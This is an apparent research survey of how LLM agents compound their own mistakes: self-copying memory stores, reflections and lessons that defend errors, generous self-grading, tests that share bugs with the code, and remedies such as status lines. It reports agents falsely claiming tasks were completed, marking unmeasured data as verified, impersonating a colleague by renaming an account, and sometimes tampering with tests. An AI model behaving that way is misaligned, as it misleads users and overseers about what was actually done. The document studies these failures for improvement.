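A wrong note does more damage when it influences later notes. Suppose a memory store holds 10 notes, 3 of them false, and the agent adds 10 more. If 6 of the new notes are false, the false share rises from 30% to 45%. If only 1 is false, the share falls to 20%. The share rises only when the new notes are false at a higher rate than the existing ones, so an agent that sometimes repeats its own errors can still end up with a lower share of false notes.

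Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, write this rule as an equation for stores that never delete anything:

$$\frac{df}{dt}=\frac{\gamma_{\text{eff}}(f)-f}{n}$$

Here $f$ is the share of records in the store that are false, $n$ is the total number of records, and $\gamma_{\text{eff}}(f)$ is the chance that the next record is false. The agent reads only $k$ records at each step. Its *copy probability*, $\gamma$, is the chance that it repeats a false record, given the share of those $k$ records that are false. Averaging $\gamma$ over the samples of $k$ records the agent could draw gives $\gamma_{\text{eff}}$.

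An agent that repeated one of its retrieved records at random would write falsehoods as often as they occur in the store, so the false share would stay the same on average. If it instead retrieved eight records and followed the majority, breaking ties with a coin toss, it would write a falsehood about 13% of the time when 30% of the store was false, and the store would improve. If 70% of the store was false, it would get worse, because the agent would write a falsehood about 87% of the time.

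### Why runs end near one of two extremes

Chen and colleagues gave five open-weight models a store of 10 records about an invented company. Nine records gave a figure with one wrong digit, and one gave the correct figure. At each of 150 steps, a program drew eight records at random, the model answered a question about the figure, and the program added the answer to the store. The prompt contained no warning about errors.

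Of 220 runs, 173 ended with more than half of the store false, which Chen and colleagues call *capture*. Another 39 ended with less than a third false, and the other 8 fell in between. The false share averaged 95% in the captured runs and 16% in the 39 cleaner runs. No run could reach 100%, because the original true record always stayed in the store.

The model could not know which figure was right, so siding with nine records against one was reasonable at first. But its later answers were copies, which it then read as further records. This circular confirmation can also ruin a store that starts out mostly correct. In a smaller test with one model, half of the 20 runs that began with one false record in 10 ended in capture.

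Few runs end with a middling share of false records because the agent becomes more likely to copy a falsehood as it retrieves more of them. To check this, Chen and colleagues replaced the model with a random process that produced a falsehood 30% of the time, regardless of what was in the store. With the random process, 113 of 300 runs ended with between 35% and 50% of records false, compared with 7 of the 220 runs with real models.

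Average drift does not fully explain the outcomes. For four of the five models, the equation predicts that the false share will fall from 90%, yet at least 68% of each model's runs ended in capture. The first few answers seem to matter a great deal. In 12 of the first 15 runs, whether the false share had risen or fallen after two steps predicted which extreme the run would reach. Chen and colleagues tested and rejected several explanations for this pattern, so its cause is still unknown.

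Two runs of Gemma 3 27B ended very differently, although seven of the first eight records retrieved in each were false. In one run, the model still answered correctly, then wrote the truth 148 times out of 150 and ended with a store that was 7% false. In the other, it wrote the planted falsehood 146 times and ended with a store that was 99.4% false. These were the model's most extreme runs, and they concerned different invented facts. Across all 220 runs, the choice of fact and the random draws that went with it explained about 58% of the variation in the final false share, while the choice of model explained 6%.

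The copy probability still accounts for most of what the model contributes. Chen and colleagues measured it on half of the invented facts and used it to simulate the process. The simulated capture rates differed from the real ones for the other half by about 7 or 8 percentage points on average.

### Real facts and other ways of retrieving them

When the fraction $f$ of false records in memory is small, a sample of $k$ records contains a false one with a probability of about $kf$. If the agent repeats a lone false record in the sample with probability $\gamma$, about $kf\gamma$ of new records are false. The false fraction therefore grows only if $\gamma$ is above $1/k$, which is 12.5% when the agent reads eight records per step. This assumes that the agent adds one record at each step and deletes none.

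Chen and colleagues tested the threshold on 36 real facts about capital cities, using another real capital as the false answer for each. At the start, 10% of each store was false. Comparing the measured copy probability with the threshold correctly predicted whether the false share would rise or fall in 353 of 360 runs. The test did not cover the size of the change.

The models were less likely to copy false records about facts they already knew well. Chen and colleagues measured this prior knowledge by asking each question repeatedly with an empty memory store. When all eight retrieved records were false, the models copied the false answer with probability 0.711 for the third of facts they knew least well and 0.411 for the third they knew best. For invented facts the probability was 1, so the experiments with the invented company overstate how readily agents copy falsehoods about the real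 world.

Larger models did no better with invented facts. Among the models that Chen and colleagues class as frontier, 85.0% of runs that began 90% false ended in capture, although the researchers had predicted less than half. This included all 20 runs of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now an older model. A more capable model has no better way of knowing an invented figure, so we can't infer much from this about how it would handle facts it could check.

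All of these results depend on the program drawing records at random from those on the topic. Memory products usually rank records by how similar they are to the query. When Chen and colleagues did this, the capture rate fell from 53% to 3% for stores that began 10% false and rose from 93% to 100% for stores that began 90% false. The ranking returned the same eight records at nearly every step, so the agent rarely read its newer answers and kept adding whichever answer the old records supported. The capture rates therefore can't be used to estimate how often real memory products fail.

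### Reflections that repeat a wrong diagnosis

Agents can also get stuck when they write about their own failures. In the Reflexion method, an agent that fails a task writes a short diagnosis, called a reflection, and reads it before the next attempt. Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026), in *Honest Lying*, examined old logs of GPT-3.5-turbo using this method in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. The agent wrote at least one reflection on 50 tasks. On 16 of those, at least half of the reflections after the first were near-copies of earlier ones.

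None of the 121 reflections on those 16 tasks mentioned the object the agent was supposed to handle, although the environment reset and presented the correct task again before every attempt. One task was to put a cool mug in a coffee machine, but all 14 reflections were about a tomato and a microwave. If the logs are right, the agent relied on its own account of the task rather than the instructions it was given. However, Dixit and colleagues identified the correct object from the names of the task files, so a mismatch between the files and the logs could also explain why the reflections consistently describe another task.

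Dixit and colleagues tested whether the reflections did harm by rerunning the 16 tasks and wiping the agent's memory before each attempt. On the first attempt, the agent solved two tasks that had taken seven and eight attempts with its reflections. It did not solve the other 14 within the 10-attempt limit.

The results for those 14 are hard to interpret because the table lists how many attempts the agent originally needed to solve each one, but also counts none of them as solved. If the listed numbers are correct, the agent solved 10 of the 14 within 10 attempts when it had its reflections, so the reflections may have helped more often than they hurt.

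A newer model, GPT-4o-mini, named the right object in all of its reflections but solved only two of the 16 tasks, so misremembering the task was not the only obstacle.

Dixit and colleagues think that reflections go wrong because the agent learns only that it failed and has to guess why. Memory got stuck in the same way on 55 of 67 online shopping tasks, where the feedback was also just success or failure, but on only 4 of 23 programming problems, where the agent could see which test had failed. The tasks differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. Even with test results, the agent could repeat a vague diagnosis. On one problem, it wrote nine times that its code did not update two variables, but never identified the input that made the code fail.

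### Lessons that defend a mistake

An agent can also remember a task correctly and still learn the wrong lesson from it. Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reflection*, call it a *self-confirmation trap* when an agent makes an error during a task and then stores a lesson that endorses or excuses the error. In their example, an agent tries to pay for a reservation change with travel certificates, which the rules prohibit. When the payment fails, the agent blames the order of its steps and stores advice to reorder them and try again, so the lesson still recommends the prohibited payment. Storing an accurate record of the failed payment would not count as a trap.

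Human annotators checked stored lessons from online retail customer-service tasks without knowing which method had produced them. When an agent wrote lessons directly from a single run, 22% were traps. The share was 16% for ReasoningBank, the memory system whose instructions Nakayashiki used, and 11% for a version that compared four runs of the same task. A review step that Zhu and colleagues designed reduced the share to 5%. Every task had at least one failed run, so traps are probably rarer in ordinary use. Zhu and colleagues do not report how many lessons the annotators checked, so the smaller differences are hard to judge.

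They then tested whether traps affect behaviour, using new tasks for which the agent's memory search returned a confirmed trap. The agent performed the same tasks with the original lesson, without it, and with a corrected version, with 60 runs in each condition.

| Lesson in memory | Agent repeated the error | Agent completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 40% |
| Removed | 30% | 55% |
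| Corrected | 20% | 65% |

The agent made the same error in 30% of runs without the stored lesson, and the lesson raised that rate to 50%.

Deleting a bad lesson from an agent's memory may not remove the error permanently. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe how it could return. A stored rule leads the agent to act wrongly, the record of that run goes into memory, and the agent later infers the same rule from the record. If a developer then deletes the original rule, the inferred copy remains.

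Wang and colleagues found that storing such rules can seriously hurt an agent's performance. Llama 4 Scout completed 54.7% of ALFWorld tasks when it wrote guidance for each task and then discarded it, but only 26.7% when it kept the guidance for later tasks. For Qwen3-Coder-Next, the rates were 96.0% and 92.7%. This comparison doesn't show that errors return by the route they describe, because rereading a bad rule could also lower the completion rate.

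Wang and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They traced stored rules back to the older rules the agent had read during the runs that produced them. They counted a rule as bad if the agent succeeded less often on tasks where it retrieved that rule. In most of the six settings they examined, rules that traced back to a bad rule were more likely to be bad themselves, by as much as 55 percentage points. But hard tasks could make both the old and the new rule look bad, so it is plausible but not yet established that deleted errors return.

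### Scores that make bad notes look good

Some memory systems attach a score to each note so that the agent can rely more on what worked. If nobody checks the agent's answers, the agent has to grade itself, and self-attribution bias suggests that its grades will be too generous. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) reports this for factual questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 31% of its own wrong answers as correct, GPT-5.4 marked 41%, and GPT-5.4-mini marked 54%.

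They then followed an agent through 1,534 questions that it had to turn into database queries. For each question, the agent retrieved the four most similar earlier attempts along with their grades, wrote a query, then graded and stored it. It marked 90% of its correct queries as correct, but also 76% of its wrong ones, so its grades did little to distinguish the two.

Asadolahi and colleagues estimate that the agent would get 32% of queries wrong if none of its trusted notes were wrong. If errors did not spread, the wrong share of the notes it marked as correct would be

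$$\frac{0.32\times 0.76}{0.32\times 0.76+0.68\times 0.90}\approx 0.28$$

But the agent's error rate rose by about 0.38 percentage points for each additional percentage point of retrieved notes that were wrong but trusted. If 45% of the trusted notes were wrong, the error rate would be about 49%, and 45% of the newly trusted notes would also be wrong, so the share would stay at 45%. The observed share was 42%, much closer to 45% than to 28%. The calculation uses figures from the same runs, so this match shows that the account is consistent but does not test it independently.

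The share of wrong notes settled in the middle here, unlike in Chen and colleagues' experiments. One likely reason is that each question was new, so the agent could not repeat an old answer. Near 45%, a 10-point rise in the share of wrong notes would raise the wrong share of new trusted notes by only about 4 points, so the increase would fade.

Memory still helped slightly overall. The agent answered 54.0% of questions correctly with its self-graded notes and 52.4% without memory. If the 32% estimate is right, a store without wrong notes would have helped far more.

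A useless note can also earn a high score when the agent's success is real, because many systems raise the score of every note the agent retrieved for a successful task. *RoMeRL* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this the *memory-reward trap*. For example, a note that the agent retrieves mostly for easy tasks will score well even if adding it to the agent's context makes no difference. This scoring method wrongly treats a note's association with success as evidence that the note caused it.

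More experience does not correct this. Suppose a system estimates a note's value by averaging the results of the $m$ tasks for which the agent retrieved it. Compared with the average result if someone deliberately included the note, the expected squared error is

$$b^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{m}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the results and $b$ is the bias from the tasks and other notes that the note happens to appear with. The second term shrinks as $m$ grows, but the first stays the same. The system therefore becomes more certain of a score that is still wrong.

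### Stores that replace old notes

A store that overwrites its entries behaves differently from one that keeps everything. Yang and colleagues consider a store with a fixed number of entries. Suppose that at each update, a good entry turns bad with a probability of at most $p_{\text{bad}}$, and a bad entry turns good with a probability of at least $p_{\text{fix}}$. In the long run, the expected share of bad entries is at most

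$$\frac{p_{\text{bad}}}{p_{\text{bad}}+p_{\text{fix}}}$$

If 5% of good entries go bad at each update and 20% of bad ones get fixed, the share of bad entries settles at 20%, whether the store began clean or full of errors. But a store that keeps everything never loses the false records it started with, and a few copies made early in the run can determine its outcome.

This limit depends on the two probabilities used to calculate it. An agent that copies its own notes is less likely to fix a false entry when the entries around it are also false. If the chance of a fix fell to 1%, the limit would be 83%.

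Overwriting can also destroy correct information, and once an agent has overwritten the only true record, searching the store again won't help. Searching again can help while the true records remain. In stores that Chen and colleagues made 90% false, four models answered correctly on only 12.5% to 23.4% of single attempts. When they had eight attempts, each with a new random sample, they answered 62.5% to 75% of the questions correctly at least once.

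## Files, tests and records that the agent has changed

In one test, a browser agent running Llama 3.3 70B had to log in to a website. It entered the username and password, clicked the login button, saw a "Logout" link and correctly concluded that the login had worked. Then it clicked that link and logged itself out. The "Login" link came back, and the agent ended the task by reporting that this link indicated a successful login.

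The "Logout" link was good evidence that the agent was logged in when it read the page, because a page normally shows one only to someone who is logged in. The agent's click then made that evidence out of date. An agent that clicks, edits and files things changes the facts, so it has to keep track of which earlier observations still hold.

The opposite mistake is to assume that an action had an effect when it did not. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun et al., 2025) describes a case in which an agent has to message two colleagues about their invalid passwords. After writing to Mike Chen, the agent tries to open the conversation with Mark Johnson but gets the click command wrong, so the page still shows Mike's conversation. The agent acts as if Mark's conversation were open and sends Mark's password to Mike.

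An agent can also corrupt a record that it or others may later consult. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", so anyone who then looked up that name could find the agent's account. It sent its question to someone else and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

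### Claiming that a task is done

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared agents' claims with the state of the environment to look for false successes. For example, an airline's agent might write that it has refunded $686 when the database has no record of a refund.

Advani examined 9,876 runs by eight model families on simulated customer-service tasks, where a program compared the final state of the database with the correct one. The agents failed in 1,730 runs. In 36% of these failures the agent's closing message claimed success, in 44% it honestly reported failure, and in the rest it was ambiguous. The false successes made up about 6% of all runs. Because the labels depend on the wording of the message, some of the false successes may be cases where the agent truthfully reported an action it should not have taken.

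The share of failures that were false successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to reason that the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. The share was 45% for airline tasks and 47% for retail, but only 3% for telecom, where the simulated customer could also check the state of the system. Having a second party who can check may well prevent false claims, but as Advani points out, telecom had only 15 false successes and differs from the other tasks in other ways.

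In AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment apps, some agents record success or failure in a database, so whether they claimed success doesn't have to be inferred from their wording. Agents recorded success in 76% of the 1,879 failed runs that had such a record. These agents used older models, such as GPT-4o. Many of the false reports of success came from agents that read a lot of data and then finished without changing any of it.

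Having another model read the transcript does little to catch these claims. Advani tried five judge models with five prompts each, and none distinguished false successes from real ones with an AUROC above 0.65, even when the prompt included the full task specification. The judges tended to treat confident wording as evidence of completion. A simple classifier based on words and phrases scored 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. Neither the judges nor the classifier checked the database, which would have shown whether the agent had completed the task.

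### Tests that share the code's mistake

Coding agents often check their work by writing tests, which run code on some input and compare the output with the expected result. Some agents tamper with tests on purpose, but an honest agent can also write a test that proves very little. If it has misunderstood the task, it may put the same misunderstanding into both the code and the expected result, so the test passes even though the code is wrong.

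In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) compared tests that models write before the code with tests they write after it. Five models wrote solutions to programming tasks, and the researchers kept faulty solutions that were fairly hard to catch. Tests written from the task description, before any code, caught 25% of the faults. Tests written after the faulty code caught about 14%, and asking for step-by-step reasoning did not seem to help.

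Tests written before the code still missed 75% of the faults, so seeing the code explains only part of the problem. The model may have misread the description in the same way both times, or the faults may have been hard to trigger. In both cases, passing these tests is weak evidence that the code is correct. Even if correct code always passed, it would be only about 1.3 times as likely to pass as faulty code when the tests were written first (1/0.75), and about 1.2 times as likely when they were written after the code (1/0.86).

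*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) gives an example of a function that used the wrong method to compare two pieces of text. A language model assumed this behaviour was intended and wrote a test that required it. If an agent later fixed the function, the test would fail, and the agent could easily conclude that its fix was wrong.

*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) reports that only 2.98% of the tests that models wrote from buggy code exposed the bug. The figure is low partly because most tests of a function check behaviour that the bug doesn't affect. More worryingly, seeing buggy code led models to write substantially more tests that passed on the buggy code and failed on the corrected version. Reasoning models tended to write more of these tests than other models when they saw buggy code, and more tests that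 exposed the bug when they saw the fixed code. They may be better at working out what the code they are given does, whether or not it is correct.

An agent that can edit both its code and its tests may make them agree without making either correct, so agreement between them is a poor sign that the work is finished. In *TDD-Agent* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), an agent wrote tests for a missing function, wrote the function, and then revised both for up to 10 rounds. In most failures, the agent's code passed its own tests but failed the software project's tests, which the agent had never seen. Still, all three models tested solved more problems when they could revise their tests than when the tests were fixed, and the tests improved over the rounds.

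### Building on code that is already broken

A mistake that passes the agent's own tests stays in the code, and later work may depend on it. In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 10 coding agents build software features in two to 10 stages, with each later stage extending the agent's own earlier code. Hidden tests checked every stage, but the agents never saw the results. The agents passed the first stage in 62.7% of runs, but the complete feature worked in 28.5%. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5.5, completed 49.3% of the features.

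After a stage that passed, the next stage's new behaviour worked 70.2% of the time, compared with 22.6% after a stage that failed. Some of this gap arises because some tasks are harder than others. Among agents on the same stage of the same task, the rates were 72.6% and 29.0%, though stronger agents would still be more common in the group that had passed. The agents mostly failed because they built on parts that didn't work, and they seldom broke features that did.

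In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent also never noticed the earlier error, according to three language models that read the transcripts. A human reviewer agreed with their labels in 56 of 60 cases. Agents noticed the error in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of them.

The agents' own tests gave them almost no warning. Across all stages, the new behaviour passed the hidden tests 50.4% of the time. When the agent's own tests passed at the end of a stage, the figure was 52.7%. A passing result therefore had a likelihood ratio of

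$$\frac{0.527/0.473}{0.504/0.496}\approx 1.1$$

in favour of the new behaviour working. The tests may still have been useful earlier in the stage, because an agent can keep editing its code until its tests pass and fix real errors on the way. But by the end, a pass told the agent very little about the errors that remained. In the stages that followed a failed one and ended with a pass, the new behaviour worked only 24.5% of the time.

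Failing tests had little effect either. In 367 stages, the agent's last test failed, and in 321 of these the agent claimed that the failure was unrelated to its work or had been there before. Many of these explanations could have been right, since 45.2% of the stages that ended with a failing test passed the hidden tests. The agent could have checked by running the same test on the code from the start of the stage, but it did so in only 23 of the 321 cases.

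The new behaviour worked only somewhat more often when the agent's tests covered every listed requirement (54.9% of the time) than when they covered only some (42.1%). A test can cover a requirement and still expect the wrong result. Wang, Wu and colleagues examined 60 stages where the agent's tests covered every requirement and passed, but the hidden tests failed. The agents had the information they needed but misread or overlooked it. In 46 stages, the correct answer for the first result that the agent got wrong was stated in the specifications or followed from them, and in the other 14 it followed from the original code.

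### Cleaning the history but not the world

*Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) shows that removing an agent's past errors from its history can backfire, because it also removes the agent's evidence that something in the world needs fixing. Developers may want to remove these errors when they compact or repair the history, since past errors can mislead the agent.

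In their first experiment, an agent had to look up values, such as the venue for one slot in a weekly plan, and enter them in a grid. The researchers took 319 runs in which the agent had entered a wrong value and stopped each one while that value was still in the grid. They prepared four versions of each run's history and had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue from each version. The table shows how many of the next two or three unfinished or incorrect slots held the right value at the end.

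| History given to the model | Slots correct at the end |
|---|---|
| Original, showing the wrong entry | 50.1% |
| Original, with a note that contained no information | 50.6% |
| Original, with a note that identified the error and gave the correct value | 65.8% |
| Rewritten to show that the agent had entered the correct value | 43.7% |

In the last version, the wrong entry and its confirmation message disappeared from the history, but the wrong value stayed in the grid. This left the right answer in the history, yet the models did worse than when they could see the original error. A model that reads that a slot is finished has little reason to go back to it, but this explains only 2.3 points of the 6.4-point drop. The rest came from other slots, and Pakhomov and colleagues have no explanation for it. The truthful note helped mostly by supplying the correct value, which a program that manages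 an agent's history often won't have.

The second experiment used AppWorld and varied the state of the database as well as the history. The researchers stopped an agent just after it had changed the database. They then either kept the change or undid it, and showed the next model a message that the operation had succeeded or failed. The table gives the share of tasks that the two models completed.

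| Message in the history | Change missing from the database | Change present in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Operation succeeded | 28.5% | 48.8% |
| Operation failed | 45.4% | 38.5% |

A false report of success when the change was missing lowered completion by 17 points compared with an accurate report of failure, while a false report of failure when the change was present lowered it by 10 points. The models did check the actual state to some extent, since they repeated the request in 52.7% of runs after a false report of success, compared with 10.4% after a true one.

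A false report of failure can also cause an agent to repeat an operation that succeeded. In tasks where the operation added a database row, Claude Sonnet 5 added the row again in 51% of runs after a false report of failure and in 4% after a true report of success. If the row were a payment or a booking, the user would end up with two.

The two messages differed in more than whether they were true, because the failure message included an explicit statement that no data had changed, while the success message was just the app's usual reply. The researchers also created the mismatches themselves, so these results don't show how often mismatches occur without intervention. In the grid task, though, agents often produced something similar on their own. Of 1,074 runs where the agent declared that it had finished, 393 ended with a wrong value for which the agent had received a confirmation message.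 The message was true, but it confirmed only that the agent had entered the value.

### A score that counted "not visible" as an answer

A record can also be misleading when the agent has been honest. *Beyond Memory* (Saboia Moreira and Sweet, 2026) describes a wiki that two researchers and their coding agents used to record experiments with a program that answers questions from websites. For two manufacturers, the wiki reported that the program had answered all 20 questions. But the scoring code counted any reply as an answer, even when the model had replied that the information was "not visible on this page".

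One researcher became suspicious after an answer about another test case cited the model's "prior knowledge" as its source. The wiki still had the individual replies from the earlier experiments, so the researcher could recount them without rerunning the experiments. Only 14 of the 20 answers for the first manufacturer and 12 for the second had supporting evidence. After the researcher fixed the scoring and reran both experiments, each scored 18.

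The false score also made the program stop exploring too early, because it was set to leave a site when it seemed to have learned all it could. It was therefore treating its own failures to find an answer as a reason to stop looking. With the fix, it extracted 54 concepts from one site instead of 16. This is only one project, but it shows why it helps to keep the original replies, since the error could not be seen from the total alone.

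### Contrary evidence in failed runs

Agents often have evidence of an error but don't act on it. Wang, Wen and colleagues examined 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems, mostly on questions that required research. In 68 of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. Agents acted on that evidence in only 7 of the 68. In 41, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it, and in another 19 an agent acknowledged it but continued as before.

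In one of the 19, a verifier was checking whether the gyms on a list were within a certain distance. It noted that the distances were "simulated", meaning that nobody had measured them, but still reported the gyms as verified. A reader who saw only the verdict would have taken it as independent confirmation, although the verifier had added no evidence to the invented distances.

These figures come only from failed runs, so they leave out cases where an agent used contrary evidence to correct itself and succeeded. They therefore don't show how often agents ignore such evidence in general. A Claude model did all the labelling, and the researchers have not yet compared its labels with a human reader's.

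An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but the response never fully removed the error. The agents typically made a new plan while keeping the false belief that had caused the problem, so the problem came back in a different form. This resembles the stored lessons that reordered the steps of a prohibited payment instead of dropping the payment.

### Hypotheses that survive contrary experiments

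An agent that does scientific research produces much of its own evidence by running experiments, which should make it easier for the agent to notice its mistakes. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b in more than 25,000 runs on tasks such as identifying an unknown molecule or simulating a material. They then had a model label the reasoning steps in a sample of the transcripts.

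In 68% of these transcripts, the agent obtained a result but did not use it. Contrary evidence led it to revise a belief in only 26%. Some of this is reasonable, since some results don't matter and some beliefs are right from the start. Agents ignored results more often in tasks with a fixed procedure (82%) than in tasks that required testing hypotheses (60%), but 60% is still high for tasks that depend on learning from each result.

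*Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026) could identify more precisely where the reasoning fails, because it used simulated organisms for which the right answer and the result of every possible experiment were known. Each organism had 20 invented genes and a hidden fault, such as a gene stuck at high activity. An agent could raise, lower or block the activity of genes and observe the effects. It then had to name the fault and propose a change that would make the organism healthy again.

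For 43 of the 60 organisms, at least one other fault fitted the initial symptoms, but an available experiment could rule it out. The agents ran at least one such experiment in 91% of their attempts on these organisms, yet named the right fault in only 30% of those attempts. In one example, an agent suspected gene G008 and tested it in three ways. Each result fitted the true fault better than G008, but the agent ran another 14 experiments and then named G008.

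Follow-up tests suggest that this behavior, which looks like stubbornness, comes from difficulty working out what each hypothesis predicts. The researchers gave seven models the records of earlier experiments and asked which of two faults was the real one. The models were right 88% to 100% of the time when the prompt also included the result that each fault predicted for each experiment, but only 51% to 74% of the time when they had to work out the predictions themselves. In a simpler test with the predictions supplied, most of the models almost always gave up a hypothesis when the evidence contradicted it.

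The models could compare how probable a result was under each hypothesis if they were given the predictions, but they often couldn't derive those predictions themselves. They may therefore have kept a wrong hypothesis because they didn't realise that their data contradicted it. They also seldom looked for experiments that would separate the true fault from an alternative. Only 24.1% of their experiments could do this, compared with 19.2% for experiments chosen at random.

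Agents named the fault correctly in 71% of attempts in which they tested the faulty gene or signal in both directions, for example by raising a gene's activity and then lowering it. When they changed it in only one direction, they named the fault correctly in 4% of attempts. The second test may have made the evidence clearer, or agents that already suspected the right gene may have been more likely to test it twice.

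The agents were much better at repairing the organisms than at diagnosing them. On organisms of medium difficulty, Claude Opus 4.6 repaired all 20 but correctly diagnosed only 55%. The agent that blamed G008 also found a repair that worked. Changing one gene can compensate for a fault in another, so a successful repair is only weak evidence that the diagnosis was right. These agents had to commit to a diagnosis before the repair, but an agent in an ordinary project could see its fix work and become more confident in a wrong diagnosis.

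## Which changes make agents weigh their inputs better

An agent that ignored its tools would never accept a wrong tool result, but it would fail at any task it couldn't do from memory. Judging a remedy therefore requires measuring both how much less the agent relies on wrong inputs and how much worse it does when the inputs are right. Many studies measure only the first.

### Asking the agent to be careful

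Yang and colleagues tested three additions to the prompt on six models, using the plausible errors from their main experiment. Under *compare*, the agent had to compare each tool return with its prior knowledge and the task's requirements. Under *verify*, it had to check conflicting returns with further tool calls, and under *disclose*, it had to report conflicts and explain its answer. The table gives the adoption rate for wrong returns, with the accuracy for correct returns in brackets.

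| Instruction | Web search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% (94.2%) | 39.0% (68.1%) | 40.2% (99.8%) |
| Compare | 67.6% (90.9%) | 29.3% (63.7%) | 31.2% (100.0%) |
| Verify | 70.0% (94.2%) | 35.2% (69.9%) | 30.4% (99.9%) |
| Disclose | 72.0% (93.3%) | 38.0% (66.4%) | 38.6% (99.9%) |

Every instruction lowered adoption, but never by as much as 10 percentage points. *Compare* also made agents doubt good results. With web search, it lowered adoption by 7.8 points when the results were wrong and accuracy by 3.3 points when they were right. Even if every avoided error became a correct answer, the instruction would raise overall accuracy only if the share of wrong results exceeded

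$$\frac{3.3}{3.3+7.8}\approx 30\%$$

Few people would keep using a search engine that bad. *Verify* didn't have this drawback, but it was at a disadvantage because the agent's further calls also returned altered results. *Disclose* is mainly a way to get agents to report conflicts, which an adoption rate doesn't measure.

How much a check helps depends on the information available to it. Tao and Yin found that new results helped agents reviewing a transcript only if the results were unaltered. The same was true of agents that started again from scratch.

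More detailed instructions for checking didn't work better than doing the task twice. Tao and Yin gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a checklist covering units, filters, denominators and whether each number belonged to the right group. When the program altered only the first relevant result, the model succeeded on 97% of the tasks with the checklist and 100% when it did each task twice without it. The checklist took 39.8 seconds per task on average, compared with 35.9 for two ordinary attempts and 16.9 for one.

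Calling the same tool again is a good check for a temporary fault. If the fault is permanent, the agent needs another way to find the answer, which no prompt wording can provide.

### Requiring the agent to state whether the tool worked

When tools return nothing usable, a small change to the prompt had a much larger effect. Sethi and colleagues required the model to begin its answer with a line giving the retrieval status as "OK" or "FAILED". Dishonest answers fell from 14.10% to 0.87%. Of the 688 items, 92 improved and one got worse.

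Telling the model to verify the tool's output was less effective. The rate was 4.51% when this instruction replaced the one to rely on the returned value, and 6.54% when the model received both. Sethi and colleagues think the status line works better because it gives the model a permitted alternative to answering. A model told only to verify may find a problem but have no approved way to respond to it.

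That is plausible, but besides the status line, the addition listed what counts as a failure, including an empty result, a redacted placeholder and unreadable text. The list closely matches the types of failure in the benchmark, so some of the gain may come from telling the model what to look for. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the list from that of the status line.

The addition also reduced dishonest answers with the standard prompts of three agent frameworks, though by less. With CrewAI's prompt, they fell from 28.29% to 6.09% on domains that had not been used to choose the addition. On the full set of domains, they fell from 13.41% to 3.56% with LlamaIndex's prompt and from 12.06% to 5.81% with smolagents' prompt.

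A developer could also have a program check for the status line and hold back any reply that omits it. More than 99% of the replies that declared a failure were honest, whereas 45.8% to 49.1% of the replies that omitted the line contained a fabrication. The check would still miss some false statements, because some replies declared the failure correctly and then gave a false reason for it.

Zhu, Xie and colleagues tested a longer format on tasks where the failure was already visible to the model. They compared an ordinary prompt, a general instruction to be transparent about missing evidence, and a prompt that required separate fields for status, evidence, limitation and next action.

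| Outcome, average of six models | Ordinary prompt | Transparency instruction | Four required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| False success | 22.8% | 9.3% | 0.8% |
| Fabricated detail | 28.3% | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| Useful reply | 74.9% | 89.2% | 98.8% |

The general instruction helped some models much more than others. It cut Claude Sonnet 5's rate of false success from 34.0% to 3.0%, but Nemotron Super 3's only from 26.5% to 20.5%. With the four fields, no model's rate was above 2.0%. The fields may have helped most when the user demanded a choice between options, because they gave the model a place to state what evidence was missing. But the wording, the rules and the format all changed together, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. The annotators could also recognise the format, which might have influenced their labels.

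Neither study included tools that worked, so we don't know how often a model that has to declare a status would reject a good result. A status line also offers little protection against a silent error, such as a tool returning last week's temperature, because the model can mistake the retrieval for a success and declare it "OK".

Sethi and colleagues suggest another approach, which they have not tested. The program around the model could detect unusable results and turn them into ordinary error messages before the model reads them. This seems promising for any failure a program can detect, because the model was almost always honest when the tool reported an error.

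### Training the model and steering its activations

Yang and colleagues also tried to train models to resist wrong search results. *Supervised fine-tuning* trains a model to imitate successful runs, and one version included runs that had succeeded despite a wrong result. *Preference training* shows the model two responses to the same wrong result and trains it to favour the one that resists it. *Reinforcement learning* rewards the model for correct answers, whether the search results are right or wrong. The table again gives the adoption rate, with accuracy when the search results are correct in brackets.

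| Training | Qwen3-30B | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.1% (92.8%) | 68.8% (94.5%) | 67.2% (95.5%) |
| Fine-tuning that includes resisted errors | 78.6% (90.7%) | 78.6% (85.6%) | 71.6% (91.9%) |
| Preference training | 78.4% (91.1%) | 67.4% (93.8%) | 66.1% (95.2%) |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.6% (92.1%) | 71.3% (94.7%) | 68.1% (95.5%) |

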